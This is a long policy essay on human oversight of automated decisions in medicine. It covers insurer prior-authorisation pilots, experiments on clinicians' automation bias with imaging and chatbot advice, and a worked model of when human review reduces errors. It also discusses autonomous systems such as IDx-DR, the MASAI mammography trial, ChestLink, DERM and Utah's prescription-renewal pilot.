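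A rule about who may refuse care doesn't help patients who are still waiting for a decision, and waits have been a serious problem in Washington State. At one university health system there, approvals took 15 to 20 days in April 2026, compared with one day for urgent requests and three for others before the pilot, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office. The report is critical of the pilot, and one health system may not be typical, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also found delays elsewhere. EFF sued for about 1,000 pages of CMS records, which it says show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm.

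Better evidence may follow, because in June 2026 Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS how many approvals, refusals and appeals there had been in each state and how long each decision took. The GAO's determination made it possible for Congress to vote on repealing the pilot.

### Why only refusals need a doctor

These rules let software approve care but require a human to refuse it, as IRCC does with study permits. The case for this difference is especially strong in insurance, because a wrongly refused patient may go without treatment or face a large bill, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Insurers already have a strong incentive to look for wrong approvals, and patients get a faster answer when software can approve routine care.

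The rule can also protect patients by making refusals expensive. Cigna expected to save about $135 for each nerve test it refused. If every refusal had required a review costing a few hundred dollars, the company would have lost money by refusing, even if its doctors always agreed with the software. Patients who needed the test would have benefited, but Cigna would also have paid for tests that did no good, and policyholders would eventually have shared that cost through higher premiums.

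Wrong approvals can harm patients too. Unnecessary surgery can cause infection or worse, and if software approves it, nobody at the insurer considers whether the patient needs it. Humans have still made a decision, since the treating doctor recommended the operation and the patient agreed, but the doctor may earn more by operating. Insurers could check a random sample of automated approvals without delaying the rest.

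Insurers also control how many cases reach their doctors. Suppose software approves 62 of every 100 requests and leaves 38 for doctors, as in Texas. If a contractor tightened the settings so that it approved only 40, the doctors would have 60 to review, 58% more. Without extra staff, they would have about a third less time for each one. Neither California's law nor Arizona's limits how many refusals one doctor may sign in a day.

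## Experiments on whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes

Even if an insurer gave its doctors half an hour for each refusal, patients would still depend on those doctors noticing when the software is wrong. To measure how often clinicians notice, researchers usually give them cases with known answers, show them incorrect software output for some of the cases, and count the mistakes they fail to catch.

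The meaning of the results depends on the comparison. A clinic considering a program needs to know whether doctors do better with it than without it, while a legislator who wants humans to make the final decision because it improves accuracy needs to know whether a doctor using the program does better than the program alone. A program can help doctors a great deal and still do better without them.

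### Wrong suggestions on scans

Radiologists sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

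| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably made them more trusting. The experiment also compared right suggestions only with wrong ones, not with readings done without suggestions, so some of the 12 images may have been hard anyway.

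A smaller 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include that comparison. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in a blood vessel, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Thirty readings per group is thin evidence, but like the mammogram results, it suggests that experience protects readers against false alarms.

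A cancer that the software misses is harder to guard against because the radiologist has no flagged finding to question. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study that tracked radiologists' eyes. The radiologists typically found 71% of the cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly suggested there was none. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So some radiologists miss a tumour because they hardly look at it, while others see it but defer to the software. Patients on a hospital ward face the same danger of being overlooked when the software raises no alert.

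### Explanations that should have given the error away

Doctors might catch a program's mistakes more often if they could see why it reached its result. The American exemption for some clinical decision support relies on this idea. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested it on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

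The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were right 73% of the time without AI. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most affected the prediction.

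The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The difference between the biased model's two results was not statistically significant.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps should have made the bias easy to spot, because they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density rather than areas in the lungs, where pneumonia would be. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour's reason is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys, and few doctors have practice reading heatmaps.

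People in this experiment followed the prediction even though the basis for it was on the screen. The American exemption doesn't cover software that analyses images, so software showing these heatmaps would not have qualified. A written explanation might work better, since doctors are used to judging written arguments.

### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half the doctors could use their usual references and GPT-4, then the model behind OpenAI's paid chatbot, while the other half had only the references. Without knowing which group a doctor was in, graders scored the doctor's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against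 each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

A doctor who had copied GPT-4's answers would have beaten nearly all the others, so automation bias can't explain this result. Part of the gap may come from how people used the chatbot. The researchers prepared their instructions to GPT-4 carefully, while the doctors improvised theirs. Of the 50 doctors, 29 used such tools less than once a month or had hardly tried them. Other doctors may have stuck with a first impression after seeing a better answer.

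Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to justify letting software diagnose patients unsupervised. Clinicians had already selected and summarized the facts in each case, which is much of the work of diagnosis. A real patient may forget to mention a symptom or mention many that are irrelevant.

Later researchers tried to close the gap. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial, used a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with the doctor on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a September 2026 study of a voice-based assistant, notes that GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance in a later trial, and that training or a purpose-built way of working may increase the benefit. It also reports a sign of over-reliance among its own participants. Doctors who learn to accept more of a chatbot's good advice may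 also become more likely to accept its mistakes.

### Planted errors in chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

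Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other half. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it averaged about 62% on the three with flawed advice. The physicians therefore resisted some of the bad advice, or never asked for it, but they did not avoid all of it.

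The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to rely on. This matters for Canada's directive because recurring training is one of the few things it requires for officers who make final decisions at Levels III and IV. The trial can't show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group without a chatbot, so we don't know whether doctors given advice that was wrong half the time did worse than they would have on their own.

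Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a possible remedy, using the newer ChatGPT-5.1. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half of them were told how accurate ChatGPT is on a standard test. For each case, they also saw a green, amber or red light with an accuracy rating, averaged from the judgments of three language models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

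This is encouraging and easy to copy, but the other three models did much of the error detection, and the physician's role was to take their warning seriously. The warning would also fail when all the models make the same mistake, and planted errors may be easier for a second model to spot than errors that models make on their own.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these trials, so doctors will get bad advice less often, but they won't necessarily catch a larger share of it. A doctor who gets bad advice in three cases out of six has more reason to stay alert than one who gets it once a month.

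Doctors in live practice may also be more careful than doctors in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (January 2026) examined whether doctors who received a chatbot's reports had copied them. A statistical classifier was barely better than chance at distinguishing those doctors' notes from the notes of doctors without reports. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but nobody had planted errors in the reports, so it is little evidence of whether the doctors would have caught one.

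### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, software and the two together in medicine and other fields. In more than 95% of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's output, so the analysis comes close to testing the final-decision rule.

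People with software did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the people alone or the software alone, whichever was better.

The average combines opposite effects. Where people alone did better than the software, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the software did better, adding a person made the results worse than the software's alone by 0.54.

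In one set of experiments, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time and the software 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the same kind of software was again right 73% of the time. Together they reached only 69%, less than the software alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the software. If so, people who can't recognize fake reviews would also have trouble noticing when the software misjudges one.

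On this evidence, a final-decision rule is most likely to improve accuracy where the official or clinician is better at the task than the program. There will be fewer such tasks as programs improve. But in the experiments with birds and reviews, people and software had the same information. A doctor who can question the patient, or a benefits officer who can phone for a missing report, may add useful information even when the software is better at interpreting the file.

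The losses came from decisions among fixed options, a category that includes approvals and refusals. For tasks such as writing or drawing, people and software together did slightly better than either alone, although that gain could have been due to chance.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers, nearly all new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements are for the second comparison, because most researchers never test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the team checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so some entries may be wrong. Still, the pattern matches what the team found by hand two years earlier.

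In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task than when both worked on the whole task. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the update they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments, so they are better treated as ideas to test in the next trial than as rules for designing a review.

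The evidence that AI helps clinicians is strongest for finding things on images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the research up to August 2026 and cites a trial with 685 patients in which software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The review classes the evidence of harm from relying on AI as coming from single or weakly designed studies that don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That caution is reasonable for the size of the effects reported by Dratsch and Qazi, but their direction is harder to doubt, because wrong output lowered accuracy in every experiment described above that tested for it.

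### When a reviewer lowers the number of errors

Whether review helps can be worked out from three numbers: how often the model is wrong (e), how often the reviewer corrects a wrong output (c), and how often the reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one (f). After review, the share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the model's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review lowers the total only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add, that is, if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

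Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and makes 3% of correct ones wrong. The table applies these rates to three models, each handling 1,000 cases. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Model's error rate | Errors without review | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
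| 2% | 20 | 12 | 29.4 | 37.4 |

The same reviewer removes a third of the weakest model's errors but nearly doubles the best model's. Review reduces errors only when the model's own error rate is above about 4.8%. If a department tested its review process on an early version of a program and then installed a better one, the review could start adding errors without the department noticing.

Suppose the reviewer comes to trust the model with the 10% error rate and corrects only 20% of its errors, while still wrongly overturning 3% of its correct outputs. The total rises to 107 errors, more than the 100 without review. But a trusting reviewer will probably overturn fewer correct outputs as well. If that rate fell to 0.5%, the total would be 84.5, which is better than no review. Automation bias therefore doesn't make review worthless by itself, because the result also depends on how often the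 reviewer overturns correct outputs.

An agency could also have people review only selected cases. Suppose the 2% model can flag the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest, and 15 of its 20 errors are among them. The same reviewer, looking only at those cases, would correct 9 errors and add between 2 and 3, leaving about 13 or 14 in total. That is fewer errors than if the reviewer checked every case or none. But nobody would look at the other 900 cases, which a final-decision rule would not allow.

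The method's main weakness is that it counts all errors equally. With the 2% model, full review removes 12 errors and adds about 29. If the 12 are missed tumours and the 29 are unnecessary second scans, most patients would accept the exchange. Full review is worthwhile whenever an error it removes is at least two and a half times as bad as an error it adds. This is another argument for the rules that let software approve but not refuse, as long as somebody has checked which kind of error the reviewers make.

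The hotel and bird results give a rough idea of the real balance between wrong answers fixed and correct answers spoiled. People spoiled four more answers than they fixed for every 100 hotel reviews, but fixed 17 more than they spoiled for every 100 birds.

### Software that checks the clinician

The clinician can also decide first and have the software look for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to do this. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and treat everything from infections to chronic disease. As an officer fills in the record, a language model reads it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must open and acknowledge a red warning but can then leave the decision unchanged.

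*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda gave a randomly chosen half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that warns them of possible mistakes. Doctors who didn't know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or roughly one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and helped write it.

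Installing the tool alone had done much less. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many serious warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then began coaching, chose a respected clinician at each site to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with everybody else's. Clinicians acted on more warnings afterwards. The share of visits with an initial red warning also fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool.

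The coaching makes this a slightly awkward example of a human making the final decision. Penda's clinicians could still decide for themselves, but their managers ranked them by how many warnings they left unresolved. Polish employment advisers had a similar reason not to disagree with their software, because the system recorded every change they made. Penda had better grounds for the pressure, since its staff had reviewed the red warnings and found most of them sound. But if the model later became worse, the same ranking would reward clinicians for following it. A fairer measure would also count the times a clinician was right to ignore a warning.

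Better decisions did not clearly make patients healthier. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was designed to measure patient outcomes and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians used AI Consult and 2.0% of the others, which was also not a significant difference. Treatment failed for only about 200 patients in total, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool was safe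 and that decisions and notes improved.

Many complaints in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does, which may be why fewer errors didn't lead to fewer failures. The software may also have improved the records more than the care, since a reviewer who reads only the record will favour a clinician whom the software prompted to write a fuller one. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of two Nigerian clinics designed to avoid this problem. Health workers drafted a plan and could revise it after the model's feedback, while physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Hospitals testing their own tools would do well to copy this design.

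### Whether doctors lose their skill

A reviewer must be able to do a task to catch errors in it, and people may get worse at tasks that software does for them. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this decline at four Polish centres that had begun to use software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy (reviewed in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did some without the software after it was introduced. The share of unassisted colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

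That is about a fifth fewer in only three months, among doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. But Zhou points to other possible explanations. The patients in the two periods differed, it isn't clear how the centres selected those who were examined without AI, and the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

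A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
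|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after its removal than before. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change.

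Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may be a habit of looking less carefully that fades once doctors stop using the software. If so, it is still a problem for a final-decision rule, because the people who review a program's output are still using it. A hospital could test for the problem by having its doctors do some examinations without the software every month and tracking what they find.

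### Green's case against oversight rules

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials may override it, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and biases, and Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't.

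Green's second objection is that an oversight rule that fails makes a doubtful algorithm look safer than it is, because a government that wants to use it can point to the official who has the last word. If the algorithm then harms someone, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose and sold it. On this view, a weak rule can be worse than none, because without it somebody might have refused to let the agency use the algorithm.

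In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 hiring and lending professionals followed unfair recommendations as readily as fair ones. People can be expected to miss discrimination because it is hard to see in a single case. Suppose software rejects 30% of women and 20% of equally qualified men. An official who sees one application at a time will find a plausible reason for each rejection. The unfairness becomes visible only when an analyst with access to all the files compares the rejection rates.

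Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and present evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Canada's directive requires an assessment and a peer review before launch, but it doesn't require agencies to check whether officers can catch the system's errors.

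One objection to requiring tests before launch is that nobody applies the same standard to the officials the software would help. If the present process makes many mistakes, delaying a better one also harms people, and Penda's patients would have waited longer for a tool that reduced errors. Another objection is that the tests may not predict what happens later. Results from Penda's first month would have been misleading about its third, and a successful test is weak evidence of how alert the same people will be after two years.

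These are reasons to keep testing, and they don't excuse an agency from starting. A test with about 100 planted errors, spread across the agency's reviewers, would be enough to estimate the share they catch to within about ten percentage points. The cases in the same test that the software got right would show how often reviewers change a correct result to a wrong one.

Green's general claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too strong. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected include many in which a person with the final say did better with the software than either did alone. But nobody can tell in advance whether a given benefits office or clinic will see the same improvement, so the demand for evidence that human oversight works is still justified.

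### Reasons other than accuracy

Defenders of the final-decision rule can answer that all these experiments count errors, while the rule also exists to keep legal power with the right official, make someone answerable and give people a hearing. Vaccaro and colleagues argue in their 2024 analysis that where law or ethics prevents full automation, the useful comparison is between people with software and people without it. Software usually helps by that measure.

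This is a good reply where a hearing is concerned. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to decide whether to stop treatment even if a program would be right slightly more often, just as people accept juries without first asking for their error rate. But if human decisions lead to 17 more wrong results in every 1,000 cases, as they did with the best model in the invented example, some people bear the consequences. A legislature that prefers human decisions should know that number and be able to say why it is worth accepting.

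The reply works less well for legal power and answerability, because both require the official to exercise judgment, which automation bias weakens. The experiments with planted errors therefore measure both accuracy and how often the person named on a decision made it.

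## Systems that act without a clinician

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which tests people with diabetes for eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Regulators have since let software handle a few other medical tasks alone. In each case they replaced a person's decision about each patient with other safeguards, such as a narrow task, a measured error rate, referral of doubtful cases, later audits or a company that accepts liability.

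### An eye test in a family doctor's office

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices any change in vision, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams. In 2018, the FDA estimated that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year.

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, tests for diabetic retinopathy in the clinic where patients already get diabetes care. An employee with a few hours' training photographs both eyes, and software analyses the images within minutes. If it finds more than mild disease, it displays an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in 12 months.

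Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues published the main trial in 2018. They tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared its results with expert readings of more detailed images. Of the 819 people they could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software caught 173 of them. It wrongly referred 65 of the other 621. After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, they estimated that the software catches 87.2% of diseased patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90.7% of healthy ones (its specificity). The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below their 85% target.

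After a positive result, a specialist examines the patient and decides on treatment, so a false alarm mostly means an unnecessary trip. After a negative result, nobody else looks at the images. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people who got a negative result from the software had the disease. It usually progresses slowly, and the next annual test gives another chance to detect it. But the same software will probably do that test too, and could miss the same signs again.

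The FDA limited the use of IDx-DR to reduce this danger. The software is for adults aged 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics must not use it for pregnant patients, whose disease can worsen quickly, or for people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. The software can't detect pregnancy from a photograph, so staff have to apply these limits correctly.

Abràmoff has said the company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's wrong results. In 2019, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous systems should do the same. This seems fairer than blaming a clinic doctor who never saw the images and often could not have interpreted them. The clinic is still responsible for testing the right patients and making the referral. Whoever is liable, an injured patient would have to show that earlier detection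 would have saved their sight.

### Whether the eye test helps patients

Risa Wolf and colleagues ran a randomized trial of the system with 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, all below the FDA's minimum age for the test. Everyone offered the test during a diabetes appointment completed it. In the comparison group, which received a referral to an eye doctor and some education about the disease, only 22% had an exam within six months. The software flagged 25 people, but it can't ensure follow-up, and nine of them did not see a specialist.

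The trial compared the software with sending patients to another clinic. A clinic could also photograph the patient's eyes and send the images to a trained human reader, as England's national screening programme does. VA has long offered something similar to veterans. A strict rule requiring a human decision would therefore still have allowed testing in primary care. However, it would have required enough human readers, and patients would not have received an immediate result, which may matter for those who are hard to reach again.

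Since the early 2010s, Scotland's programme has used simpler software to set aside images that show no disease, so that human readers can concentrate on the rest.

An approved system's trial results don't automatically apply to other products or patients. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven retinal screening algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. The companies that made the algorithms took part anonymously, so a hospital could not use the results to choose a product. When Google tried a different system in Thai clinics, the system rejected about a fifth of the images because of poor lighting and other problems, and some patients had to travel to a specialist for no medical reason. Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, but it can make automated screening much less convenient.

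Few clinics have adopted these tests. Kevin Wu and colleagues found about 15,000 insurance claims for AI retinal screening up to mid-2023 in a database that covers much of the United States, where more than 30 million people have diabetes. A rule requiring a human to make the final decision would so far have delayed results for many fewer people than the number who need an immediate result.

### One radiologist instead of two

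In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss cases where they disagree. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång at Lund University, tested whether AI could replace some of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI.

The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for higher-risk mammograms they also saw marks on suspicious areas. They decided in every case whether to call the woman back for more tests.

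| | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

In a screening trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The investigators had decided in advance to accept an increase of less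 than 20%, so the trial shows AI screening was not much worse by this measure and may have been better.

At least one radiologist looked at every image in the MASAI trial, so the news reports that cite it as evidence that AI can read mammograms without radiologists are wrong. The trial would have met even a strict rule that a human must make the final decision. It also shows that keeping a human decision doesn't require keeping as many radiologists as before. A rule that required two people to decide, as the AI Act does for some facial recognition, would have prevented the reduction in radiologists' work.

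The remaining radiologist also has a harder job. There is usually no longer a second radiologist who might catch a cancer the first overlooked, and the AI may show a low risk score that is wrong. The trial's results make it unlikely that this did much harm overall in Sweden, where the radiologists were used to reading many mammograms.

### Normal X-rays and harmless moles

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on some chest X-rays without a radiologist seeing them. It does this only for X-rays it classifies with high confidence as showing nothing abnormal, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In 2022 it received the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union.

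Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Expert radiologists had judged 429 of the images normal and 1,100 abnormal. The software cleared 120 of the normal X-rays and 10 of the abnormal ones. It therefore caught 99.1% of the abnormal images, compared with 72% for the hospitals' original reports. The radiologists who wrote those reports may have left out some minor findings because they didn't matter for treatment.

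A patient whose X-ray the software has cleared needs to know how often cleared X-rays are abnormal. Of the 130 cleared X-rays, 10 were abnormal, or one in 13. With the same software, this rate would be lower in a clinic where most patients are healthy and higher in one where even more are sick. A hospital therefore can't rely on another hospital's error rate without considering how its own patients differ.

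ChestLink would have removed only 8.5% of the X-rays from the radiologists' workload. It could clear more if its makers accepted less certainty. In a 2024 study of another program, Plesner and colleagues found that it could clear about half of unremarkable X-rays while missing critical findings no more often than the original radiology reports did. But the program's mistakes were more serious on average, which a comparison of error counts alone would not have shown.

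A CE mark allows a company to sell the software but doesn't settle whether a hospital may use it without a radiologist. EU radiation law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for each medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. Britain's radiation rules also require a trained person to make a recorded evaluation of each exposure. In 2023, NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, found too little evidence to recommend AI for chest X-rays of people referred by their family doctors, even with a clinician reviewing each image.

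Britain has been more willing to let software decide that a skin lesion is benign. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of moles and other lesions when a family doctor suspects cancer. If it classifies a lesion as benign, the clinic can discharge the patient without a dermatologist reviewing the photograph. In 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. That year DERM also received a European CE mark for autonomous use, as a device in the highest risk class.

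Dermatologists are scarce, and most people with a suspicious mole don't have cancer, so software that discharges patients with harmless lesions could help people with melanoma get an appointment sooner. But NICE wanted more evidence on people with black or brown skin, who were rare in the studies. Software can perform very well on average but poorly for a small group, and people who are wrongly discharged may not learn of the mistake for months. A clinic could require a dermatologist to review patients from groups the studies barely covered and let the software discharge the others.

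### How Utah lets software renew prescriptions

An eye test or an X-ray classifier answers one fixed question, whereas a chatbot that renews prescriptions has to ask the right questions first. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The service opened in January 2026.

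A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The software must pass the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complicated, or the patient may be having a bad reaction. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back to one of the company's physicians. Patients must also see a clinician, in person or by video, after a limited number of renewals.

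The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants and birth-control pills. It excluded controlled substances, and Doctronic left out injectable drugs. Most drugs on the list are routine for most people, but it also includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose correct dose can depend on the patient's kidney function. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them.

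The agreement reduces the doctor's role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients in the original plan | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state later made the first phase stricter. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the state's approval before it can advance. This prevents hundreds of easy statin renewals from counting as evidence about blood thinners. Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a review of 10% of cases, much less than the agreement requires.

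Reviewing 250 cases can't rule out rare mistakes. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (the usual rule divides three by the number of cases). If they found none among 1,250, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals in every 100,000.

A monthly audit could also miss a rare problem. Suppose the program grows to 10,000 renewals a month and 10 of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 65%. The doctor would still have to recognize the mistake. Utah could improve the chance of catching such mistakes by reviewing more renewals for riskier drugs and for patients who take several medicines, and by asking patients a few weeks later whether anything went wrong.

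### What the first results show

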